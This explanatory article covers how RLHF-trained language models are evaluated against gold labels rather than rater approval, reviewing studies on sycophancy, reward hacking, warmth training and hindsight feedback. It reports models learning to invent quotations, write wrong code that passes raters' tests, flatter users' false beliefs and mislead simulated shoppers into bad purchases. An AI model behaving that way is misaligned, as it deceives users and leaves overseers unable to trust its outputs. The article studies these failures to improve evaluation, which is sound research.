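# Evaluating Feedback-Trained Models Against Ground Truth or Expert Judgment

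## Training on human approval and grading by the same kind of raters

Developers train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. A model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage called post-training, and much of this stage depends on people's judgments of the model's answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human ratings or comparisons.

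Developers often check whether the training worked by asking people to judge the model again. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that much research treats human evaluation as the ground truth, although the ratings often come from anonymous, untrained users who may spend a minute on each answer. Shared-rater evaluation means grading a model with the same kind of people, under the same conditions, as those whose approval trained it. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, training can reward the model for making it, and the evaluation will then count the same error as a success.

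### How RLHF works

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) traces the method to 2017 work on game playing and robotics. A 2020 study of text summarization made it popular for language tasks. The procedure has three steps.

Developers begin by collecting many thousands of comparisons. For each one, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human labeler marks the better one.

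They then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs human raters prefer. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry model is usually used to relate rewards to raters' choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Raters should therefore split evenly between two answers with equal rewards, and should prefer an answer whose reward is one point higher about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predicted splits match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

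In the last step, the developers optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model replaces human raters here because people are too slow and expensive to score every output during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes some variants that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. These variants still learn from the same human choices, so most of what follows applies to them too.

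Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. R* is what the developer wants, such as a working program or a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several. R-human is what individual raters report in practice, under time pressure, when they may overlook subtle mistakes or approve an answer because it is assertive, flattering or long. R-train is the automatic reward that stands in for R-human during training, normally the reward model's output.

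A model can exploit the gap between R-train and R-human by producing text that scores well, but people can see that the text is bad and reject it. Wen and colleagues give the example of a summarizer trained on a word-overlap score that wrote barely readable summaries. The gap between R-human and R* is worse because the people checking the output are the ones who make the mistake. A shared-rater evaluation measures R-human, so it can reveal flaws in the reward model but not the raters' own errors.

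### How a rater bias reaches the model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The best-known public case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically how this bias passes from raters to a model. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

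The bias towards agreement enters when developers fit the reward model. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can move the two groups' rewards apart. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer, averaged over these pairs, is positive. If the model describes them badly, the average must exceed a positive margin set by the fitting error. Raters can lean towards agreement in most pairs without making the average positive, because a few pairs in which they reject the endorsing answer almost unanimously can outweigh many mild preferences for it.

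Optimization then amplifies whatever the reward favors. In the idealized solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer equals the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developers optimize. An undesirable trait becomes more frequent exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's answers.

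Training can amplify a modest preference among raters. Suppose that on some prompt raters choose an answer that endorses the user's false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time, and that the answers differ in no other way. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A starting model that endorses the belief half the time will do so 60% of the time after training with β = 1, and 88% of the time with β = 5. If the same raters compare the β = 5 model with the starting model on this prompt, they will prefer the new one in about 54% of pairings, so the evaluation will report an improvement even though the share of answers that correct the user has fallen from 50% to 12%.

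The drift scales with the product of the two groups' shares in the starting model's answers, so a model that almost always corrects the false belief before RLHF will change very little under moderate optimization pressure.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, with instructions to endorse the mistake in 64 and correct it in the other 64. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then tested best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

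So human feedback does not push towards flattery on every prompt, and on most of these it pushed in the right direction. The experiment also starts from finished reward models, so it is good evidence that optimization follows a reward's bias but weaker evidence about where that bias came from. The argument that it comes from human raters rests on the theorems, which assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimization, and on an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also offer a conjecture, apparently still untested, that the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is the most likely to share the misconception.

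Averaging labels across many raters removes random errors, but not a bias that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument for raters who work in distress, tracing how a systematic shift in their labels could survive aggregation and enter the learned reward. Because its parameter values are illustrative, the paper shows that aggregation is not guaranteed to dilute the shift, but it does not establish the size of the effect.

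### Approval, correctness and rater error

Measuring any of this requires a gold label for each output, meaning the answer or verdict treated as true, whether it comes from an answer key, a test suite or careful experts. With gold labels in hand, four quantities matter:

- Correctness is the share of outputs that are right by a standard independent of the raters.
- Approval is the share of outputs that raters accept, prefer or rate highly.
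- The human false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct.
- The evaluation error rate is the share of all rater verdicts that disagree with the gold label.

Simple accounting ties them together when the verdict is "correct" or "incorrect". Write c for correctness, t for the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f for the human false positive rate. Then approval A and evaluation error E are

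A = ct + (1 − c)f

E = c(1 − t) + (1 − c)f

Approval and rater error both include the term (1 − c)f, the share of outputs that are wrong but that raters accept. When f rises and nothing else changes, both go up by the same amount.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 outputs, they accept 40 of the 50 correct ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, so approval is 60%. Their error rate is 30%, because they reject 10 correct outputs and accept 20 wrong ones. If RLHF then makes the wrong outputs more convincing, and f, the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, rises from 0.4 to 0.6, they accept 30 wrong outputs instead of 20. Approval rises to 70% and rater error to 40%, while correctness stays at 50%.

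Real progress can produce the same approval figure. If the raters stay as they were, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4, and correctness rises from 50% to 75%, approval again goes from 60% to 70%. A developer who sees only the ratings cannot tell the two cases apart. Gold labels would show the difference. So would the evaluation error rate, which falls to 25% when the progress is real, but computing it also requires gold labels.

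The first identity is an old one from medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the raw approval score overstates correctness when true correctness is below 75% and understates it above that point, because raters then see few wrong outputs to accept and many right ones to reject. One can estimate t and f on a sample with gold labels, then solve the identity for correctness, c = (A − f)/(t − f).

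This correction is useful, but it fails if t and f come from a different model than the one under test. With the old value f = 0.4, the formula turns the more persuasive model's 70% approval into 75% correctness, which is further from the truth than the raw score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, though with model judges and no RLHF. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with a single set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. RLHF can change how convincing a model's wrong answers are, so a developer who compares a model before and after training should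 measure f on both versions.

### What makes an evaluation independent

For this purpose, an evaluation is independent when its mistakes differ from those that training rewarded. This can be achieved in three ways. The evaluator can apply a different criterion, such as whether a program passes a test suite rather than whether someone thinks the code looks right. The judge can have more time, relevant expertise, or tools for checking claims than the original raters had. Or the judge can wait for later evidence, for example by rating a piece of advice after learning how it turned out. None of these methods guarantees a correct verdict, but each adds information that the training raters lacked or did not use.

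Hiring new raters adds no such information if they resemble the old ones and work under the same conditions. It does guard against the possibility that the model has adapted to the quirks of particular raters or of the reward model, but not against adaptation to habits that raters share. The evaluators whom Wen and colleagues recruited for their question-answering and programming experiment did not provide the training reward, and they still accepted wrong outputs more often after RLHF.

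Nor does a bigger panel help much. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels of model judges, but the algebra concerns only scores and holds for people as well. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's mean error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than two. Agreement within the panel doesn't show that its scores are accurate. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have a feature that leads every judge to overrate it by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that, without further assumptions, detecting an error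 shared by all judges requires some measure of quality from outside the panel.

A model judge trained on the same kind of ratings provides even weaker evidence. Gehrmann observes that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics both take a text and output a score for its quality. A judge fitted to human preferences is a reward model, and the better it imitates the raters, the more closely it reproduces their errors. Gehrmann wants the two research fields to share methods but warns against using the same scorer for both training and evaluation, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

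Combining several automatic judges has the same limit as combining people. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, report that ensembles of reward models reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it, because all the members have similar error patterns. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed the same problem on grade-school mathematics, where they could check answers against the true ones. They trained a small model using only a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct. Accuracy first rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, as the model filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging four different judges smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the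 true answer on 10% of the training prompts prevented it, and even 1% largely did.

That result is encouraging for anyone who can get only a few gold labels, but it comes from one small model on problems with a single numerical answer. The outside measure also has errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single quality measure cannot be distinguished from an error shared by every judge on the panel. They propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, preferably with different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

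## Comparing human approval with verified answers

Human approval alone can't show whether RLHF has made a model more accurate or only more convincing. To tell which, an evaluator can test the model on tasks with known answers and have people judge the same outputs without seeing those answers.

### How the design works

The evaluator picks tasks that have gold labels and were not used in training. The model attempts each task once before RLHF and once after. Raters judge the outputs under conditions similar to ordinary labelling, with a few minutes for each. They cannot see the gold label or tell which version wrote the output. No rater judges the same task twice, because the first judgment would make the second easier.

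A better model should get more approval, so a rise in approval isn't suspicious by itself. Suppose raters accept a share t of correct outputs and a share f of incorrect ones. If t and f stay the same, a change of Δc in the share of outputs that are correct changes approval by (t − f)Δc. If approval rises by more than that, t or f has risen. A rise in t is harmless, and may only mean that the model explains its correct answers better. Measuring f for both versions of the model shows whether raters are accepting a larger share of incorrect outputs.

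Comparing f before and after training can also be misleading. If training teaches the model to solve all the easy tasks, the remaining wrong outputs are all on hard tasks, where raters miss more errors. f then goes up even though the wrong outputs are no more persuasive than before. Counting false positives only on tasks that both versions got wrong removes this effect, but it ignores tasks that only one version failed.

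### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues applied this design to reading comprehension and programming, with about 150 hours of human evaluation.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text, usually words or parts of words). Each question originally had four choices, and three to five people with no time limit had established the right one. Wen and colleagues kept the right choice and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one of the two and argue for it.

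The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the result, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Answer keys and test suites contain mistakes, but both versions of the model were graded against the same ones.

The starting models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. One was a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had learned to imitate human answers and arguments, and the other was a DeepSeek coding model that had learned to imitate reference programs. Wen and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning on three different rewards:

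- The task-specific reward for QuALITY came from a reward model fitted to human verdicts on answers and arguments, which an earlier debate experiment had collected without a time limit.
- The general reward for QuALITY came from a reward model fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and choose the better response.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest of its unit tests and 0 otherwise.

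The programming reward stands in for a human rater because no large enough set of human verdicts on programs existed. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues saw that their raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and modeled the reward on that habit. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the full test suite's correlation with the raters' verdicts (0.49).

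For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through the freelance platform Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to read the question, the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was right. For APPS, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who had experience in Python. These students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for APPS, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They were better raters than the anonymous users who supply much preference data, so their mistakes are harder to dismiss.

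Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so 50%, or "unsure", counted as rejection. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset. The two versions of the model were both right or both wrong on 200 of them, in balanced numbers, and only one version was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to represent the whole test set. They computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, which would be roughly 100 in each setting.

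| Setting | Approval | Correctness | Evaluation error rate | Human false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | little or no gain | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | little or no gain | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two-test reward | +14.3 points | little or no gain | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The same figures can be used to work out which outputs gained the extra approval. Adding the identities for approval and evaluation error gives (1 − c)f = (A + E − c)/2. If correctness didn't change, the share of all outputs that were wrong but approved must have grown by half the sum of the changes in approval and evaluation error. That is about 11 points with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 in programming. The share that were right and approved fell by about 5 points with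 the task-specific reward, rose by about 1 with the general reward and stayed about the same in programming, so the entire gain in approval in programming came from wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up making the wrong judgment more than half the time.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the result was not driven by a few who were easily misled. The average increase was statistically significant in all three settings, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's output. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY for both versions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

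### What the misleading outputs looked like

Both the starting and the trained QuALITY models invented evidence for wrong answers, but the starting model's evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. In one question about open-access publishing, the wrong answer was that redirecting funds would bring publishers more money. The starting model defended it with general remarks about subscriptions and fees. The trained model supplied what looked like quotations, with dollar figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and a rater agreed with it because of the statistics.

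The trained model also chose genuine fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. It defended one answer throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. The trained model's causal fallacies were also subtler.

In programming, the first test a rater wrote usually exposed the starting model's mistakes. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. These programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on testing. They also had fewer out-of-bounds errors (reading past the end of a list), which raters tended to look for first.

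An innocent explanation for some of this is that a nearly correct program can be hard to fault. Wen and colleagues give the share of official tests passed for four pairs of wrong programs. In two of the pairs, the trained model's program passed fewer tests than the starting model's (26.8% against 58.3% in one case) but still got past the rater. Four hand-picked pairs can't show how common this is.

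The programming reward also directly reinforced this behaviour, since a program that passed two simple tests earned full marks however it did on the rest. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a reward closely matches raters' shallow checks, but weaker evidence that a reward model trained on real verdicts would match them as closely.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs without raters by using a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. A similar probe had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour in another model almost perfectly. Their probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, so it could not replace the gold labels.

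### The failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their training procedure as standard practice and contrasted it with earlier studies that had made models misleading on purpose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that description. They had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI models, and began by re-running the published code for QuALITY with the general reward. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward went up during training while accuracy slipped.

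But each trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already picked B 88.5% of the time. When right answers are split evenly between two letters, a model whose answers don't depend on the question will score 50%, however strongly it favours one letter. This fits the accuracy Chandna and colleagues reported in this setting, about 52% before training and 50% after. Training didn't improve accuracy, but the model's answers had hardly depended on the questions even before training.

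The researchers traced the problem to missing text. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o rated the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These ratings come from a single model, which answered 5–8% of the questions wrongly even with the full story, but an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion.

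The reward model received even less information: the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. It couldn't check whether a quotation was real or whether the story supported the answer, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right. Both QuALITY rewards had this flaw. When neither a model nor the judge training it can see the evidence, the model has a strong incentive to invent quotations and hardly any way to learn the right answer.

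Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size that can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and gave the reward model a new prompt that distinguished verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, and the model's answers became fairly evenly split between the two letters.

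To find out which repair mattered, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy fell back to little better than chance, which shows how much the full story mattered. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Their summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, which the ablation contradicts. Something about Llama 3.1 or the new prompts was enough to remove the pattern, and they did not test these two changes separately.

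Chandna and colleagues defined reward hacking narrowly, as a rising reward with falling accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed that people approved more of the outputs while accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy in the ablation stayed near chance, so the arguments for wrong answers might still have become more convincing to people. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so they can't say whether this happened.

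The other settings remain untested. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although they note that it was missing the same information. For APPS, they inspected the code and found that it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit could encourage dense, hard-to-read code, which Wen and colleagues observed. But in the version posted in December 2025, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

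### The reply and what each side has shown

That version also contains a reply from the original authors, who describe the experiment as a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions. On this view, the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They still call the behaviour unintended because they did not prompt the model to deceive people, fine-tune it on deception or explicitly reward deception.

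They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to simulate raters who don't have time to check a long article, as in earlier debate experiments on QuALITY. They argue that this is realistic because popular training software commonly truncates inputs and many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories have it.

The last comparison is weak. As Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the debate experiments had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. The 2024 paper also doesn't mention the truncation or the missing story, so its readers could not have known that the procedure it calls standard included them. The point about truncation is stronger, since many developers train on shortened inputs. But a developer could tell from a glance at the outputs that a model always answers B.

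The dispute doesn't invalidate the human results, and in one respect it makes them more striking. The evaluators had the full passage, although only for three minutes, while the reward model had none of it. Yet the arguments the model learned to write for that reward model also persuaded the evaluators. Wen and colleagues have therefore shown that a reward that can't track correctness can produce outputs that mislead careful, paid raters, but not that a competently built RLHF pipeline does the same on QuALITY.

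Chandna and colleagues have shown that RLHF with the general reward can greatly improve accuracy when the model and the reward model see the evidence. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice. Their repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody appears to have measured whether raters accept those wrong answers more readily than the starting model's. The false positive rate can rise even as accuracy improves. Repeating the original human evaluation on the repaired model would settle the matter.

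### Controls that such a study needs

The inputs must contain the answer. An evaluator can test this on the exact text that reaches the model, after any shortening, and work out how far an honest model could improve. If a share s of the inputs is sufficient and the model has to guess among k options on the rest, its best expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/k

GPT-4o's estimate for the cut training stories gives an s of about 0.11. With k = 2, the ceiling is about 56%, though clues in the wording of the options might raise it slightly. The starting model was already at about 52%, so correctness had room for a real gain of only about 4 points. The finding that approval rose but correctness did not is therefore weak evidence about RLHF.

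The reward model needs its own test. On held-out questions, the evaluator can pair an argument for the right answer with an argument for a wrong one and count how often the reward model scores the right one higher. If it does so only half the time, its scores give no information about correctness, and training against them can only change the style of the answers. This test needs no human raters and would probably have exposed the missing stories before training began.

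Checking for constant answers takes even less work. The evaluator reports how often the model picks each option, and how often it is right when the key is A and when the key is B. A model that picks B 88.5% of the time regardless of the question is right on 88.5% of the questions whose key is B and 11.5% of those whose key is A. Reporting only the 50% average across the two groups would leave out this difference. Swapping the order of the two options gives the same information, since a model that answers based on the question should change its letter.

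The evaluator must also show that the chosen model and training method could have improved correctness. Wen and colleagues tested this by training the same starting models on gold labels, rewarding right answers on QuALITY and programs that passed every test on APPS. They then had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the original rewards. On QuALITY, training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and raters often marked themselves unsure.

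They took this as a sign that their training code worked, and it does show that the algorithm could raise correctness when the reward depended on it. But scoring answers against gold labels doesn't require reading the story. Replacing the reward model with gold labels therefore removed one of the two faults that Chandna and colleagues later found, so the test could not reveal that fault. The control works only alongside a separate check that the original reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

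The gold-label run also provides a comparison for the human results. Any training can change how a model writes, and raters may react to that change. If the same raters accept far more wrong outputs from the approval-trained model than from the gold-trained one, the cause is more likely to be the reward than training itself. Wen and colleagues found a difference in this direction. It is some of their best evidence that the reward mattered, though it doesn't show that the reward was realistic.

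### Scoring rater-pleasing models without raters

Human verdicts are the expensive part of this design, so a cheaper version omits them. The evaluator trains a model towards a trait that raters are known or expected to like, and scores it on tests with answer keys before and after training. This can show that the trait makes the model less accurate, but not that people would accept the extra errors, because the evaluator never measures approval or f.

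Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied warmth, which developers often cultivate in chatbots. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, so the experiment involved no reward model or RLHF. They had GPT-4o rewrite in a warmer style all 3,667 responses from 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer.

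An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o was told to preserve every factual detail, keep additions short, and add empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. If it followed these instructions, the rewriting added no new falsehoods to the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals, which would catch a common fault but could easily miss one that affected 1% of responses. Validating users' feelings is also close to agreeing with their beliefs, so the training may have encouraged some sycophancy by design.

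Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers: general trivia (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medical exams (MedQA). GPT-4o graded the responses against the answers, and they validated its grades against human annotations. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract reports a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all of these averages for plain questions.

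Warm models made more errors than the originals, and the gap grew when the user revealed something personal or stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

As with QuALITY, the interpretation of the result depends on the controls. Any fine-tuning can make a model less capable, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm versions on MMLU and GSM8K, standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Scores hardly changed, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also wrote shorter responses, which contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

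For their most informative control, they trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style, which they describe as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They were always lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was significant in 79% of the comparisons. If the conversations or the training settings had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made more errors too.

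*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth is responsible. It argues that a change in the distribution of training data can degrade a model whatever the tone, and that the comparison requires a neutral baseline, trained on the same data with no particular style. Cold rewriting doesn't provide this baseline, because a cold style could itself affect accuracy. Suppose that training on these conversations lowers any model's accuracy by 7 points, that a cold style raises it by 7 points, and that a warm style has no effect. The warm models would get worse and the cold ones would hold steady, roughly as Ibrahim and colleagues observed, even though warmth did no harm.

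That would require a fairly neat cancellation, and another result makes it less likely to be the full explanation. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, without training them, accuracy also tended to fall. The drops were smaller and less consistent than with training, but reached 12 to 14 points for two of the models when the user stated a false belief. A shift in training data can't explain those drops. The neutral baseline is still the right control for measuring the size of the training effect, and it is easy to add with one more run on the unrewritten responses.

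The later paper also trains models by reinforcement learning on a reward for empathy, with terms for length and response quality. This is closer to RLHF than training models to imitate rewritten answers, because a model that optimizes a reward can find ways to score well that weren't in any example. But an empathy score isn't human approval, and a reward that includes response quality may protect accuracy in a way that raters' preferences would not.

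This design requires tests in which the favoured trait can conflict with the truth. The effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found barely appeared on MMLU and GSM8K, because multiple-choice questions and maths problems give a model little occasion to be warm at the expense of accuracy. Trivia questions revealed the effect much better once the researchers added a sentence in which the user guessed wrongly.

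## Judging advice and ideas after their results are known

Most advice can't be checked against an answer key. Whether a laptop suits its buyer or a research project succeeds depends on what happens after the conversation, so someone who rates the advice as soon as the conversation ends doesn't yet know the outcome. An evaluator can instead collect a hindsight rating, which a rater gives after learning how the advice or idea turned out.

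### Why an immediate rating is a forecast

A customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy can tell right away whether the reply was clear and polite. To judge whether it was useful, the customer has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and nearly everything they know about the television may have come from the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on ratings given before the outcome is known rewards a model for making users too optimistic.

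Their argument can be put in a simplified form. Let y be the chatbot's output, a(y) the action the user takes after reading it, and u(a, s) the value of that action when the true state of the world is s. Then:

- An immediate rating reflects the average of u(a(y), s) over the states that the user thinks likely after reading y.
- A hindsight rating reflects u(a(y), s) in the state that turned out to be true.

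A model's output affects an immediate rating by changing both what the user does and the beliefs the user relies on to judge that action. If the user gives the rating after learning the true state of the world, only the effect on the action remains, so false optimism no longer raises the rating.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has a certain feature and −1 if it doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that it does. A chatbot that convinces the customer the chance is 90% makes the sale. The customer then expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the true expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A chatbot that gives the correct figure makes no sale, so the customer gets 0. Ratings given immediately favour the misleading chatbot, 0.8 to 0, while ratings given after the outcome is known favour the honest one, 0 to −0.6 on average.

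Liang and colleagues also work out how much of the future a rater needs to see. They assume that benefits count for less the later they arrive, by a factor γ per time step. If the rater sees N steps, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two models by at most

γ^(N+1) · R/(1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9, this limit is about 3.1R after 10 steps and 0.05R after 50. Waiting therefore always helps in the end, but a rater who looks too early can still be badly wrong.

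A rater who knows the outcome also remembers the conversation, and may still give a charming chatbot some credit for its manner. But the rater will give it less credit for a false claim once the outcome has shown that the claim is false.

### Training in a simulated marketplace

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop, where a chatbot helps a customer choose between three versions of a product, such as three televisions. Each version has a price and eight features, and each feature is listed as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees the whole listing, but the customer has to ask it about the features. The customer has one absolute requirement and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

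The true utility U of a visit depends on the requirement and the purchase:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- U = −1 if the item fails the requirement.
- U = (lowest price of any option that meets the requirement)/(price paid) if the item meets it.

In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify the resolution. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 1438/1860, or about 0.77. The model trained on immediate feedback described B as an 8K television and the cheapest choice, so the customer bought it. That purchase presumably fails the requirement and scores −1. The model trained with hindsight recommended C.

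In training, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took the place of human raters. It played the customer, compared conversations from two shops and chose the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues still call training on these immediate choices RLHF. In the hindsight version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulated the result of each purchase and showed it to the customer. Under "partial hindsight", which they used in most experiments, the customer learned only about the purchased item.

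To check the simulated customer, the researchers asked 30 people to compare the two shops in each of 10 scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all 10, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, since a model that agreed with the majority 74% of the time would still match all 10 about one time in twenty.

Reinforcement learning on immediate feedback produced a model that customers rated highly but that left them worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing, which would have given a utility of 0. The model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true utility of −0.71. When the same starting model was trained with partial hindsight, its satisfaction rating was only 0.41, but its utility was 0.18. Liang and colleagues found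 the same pattern with a method that trains directly on comparisons, and in simulated restaurant and course recommendations.

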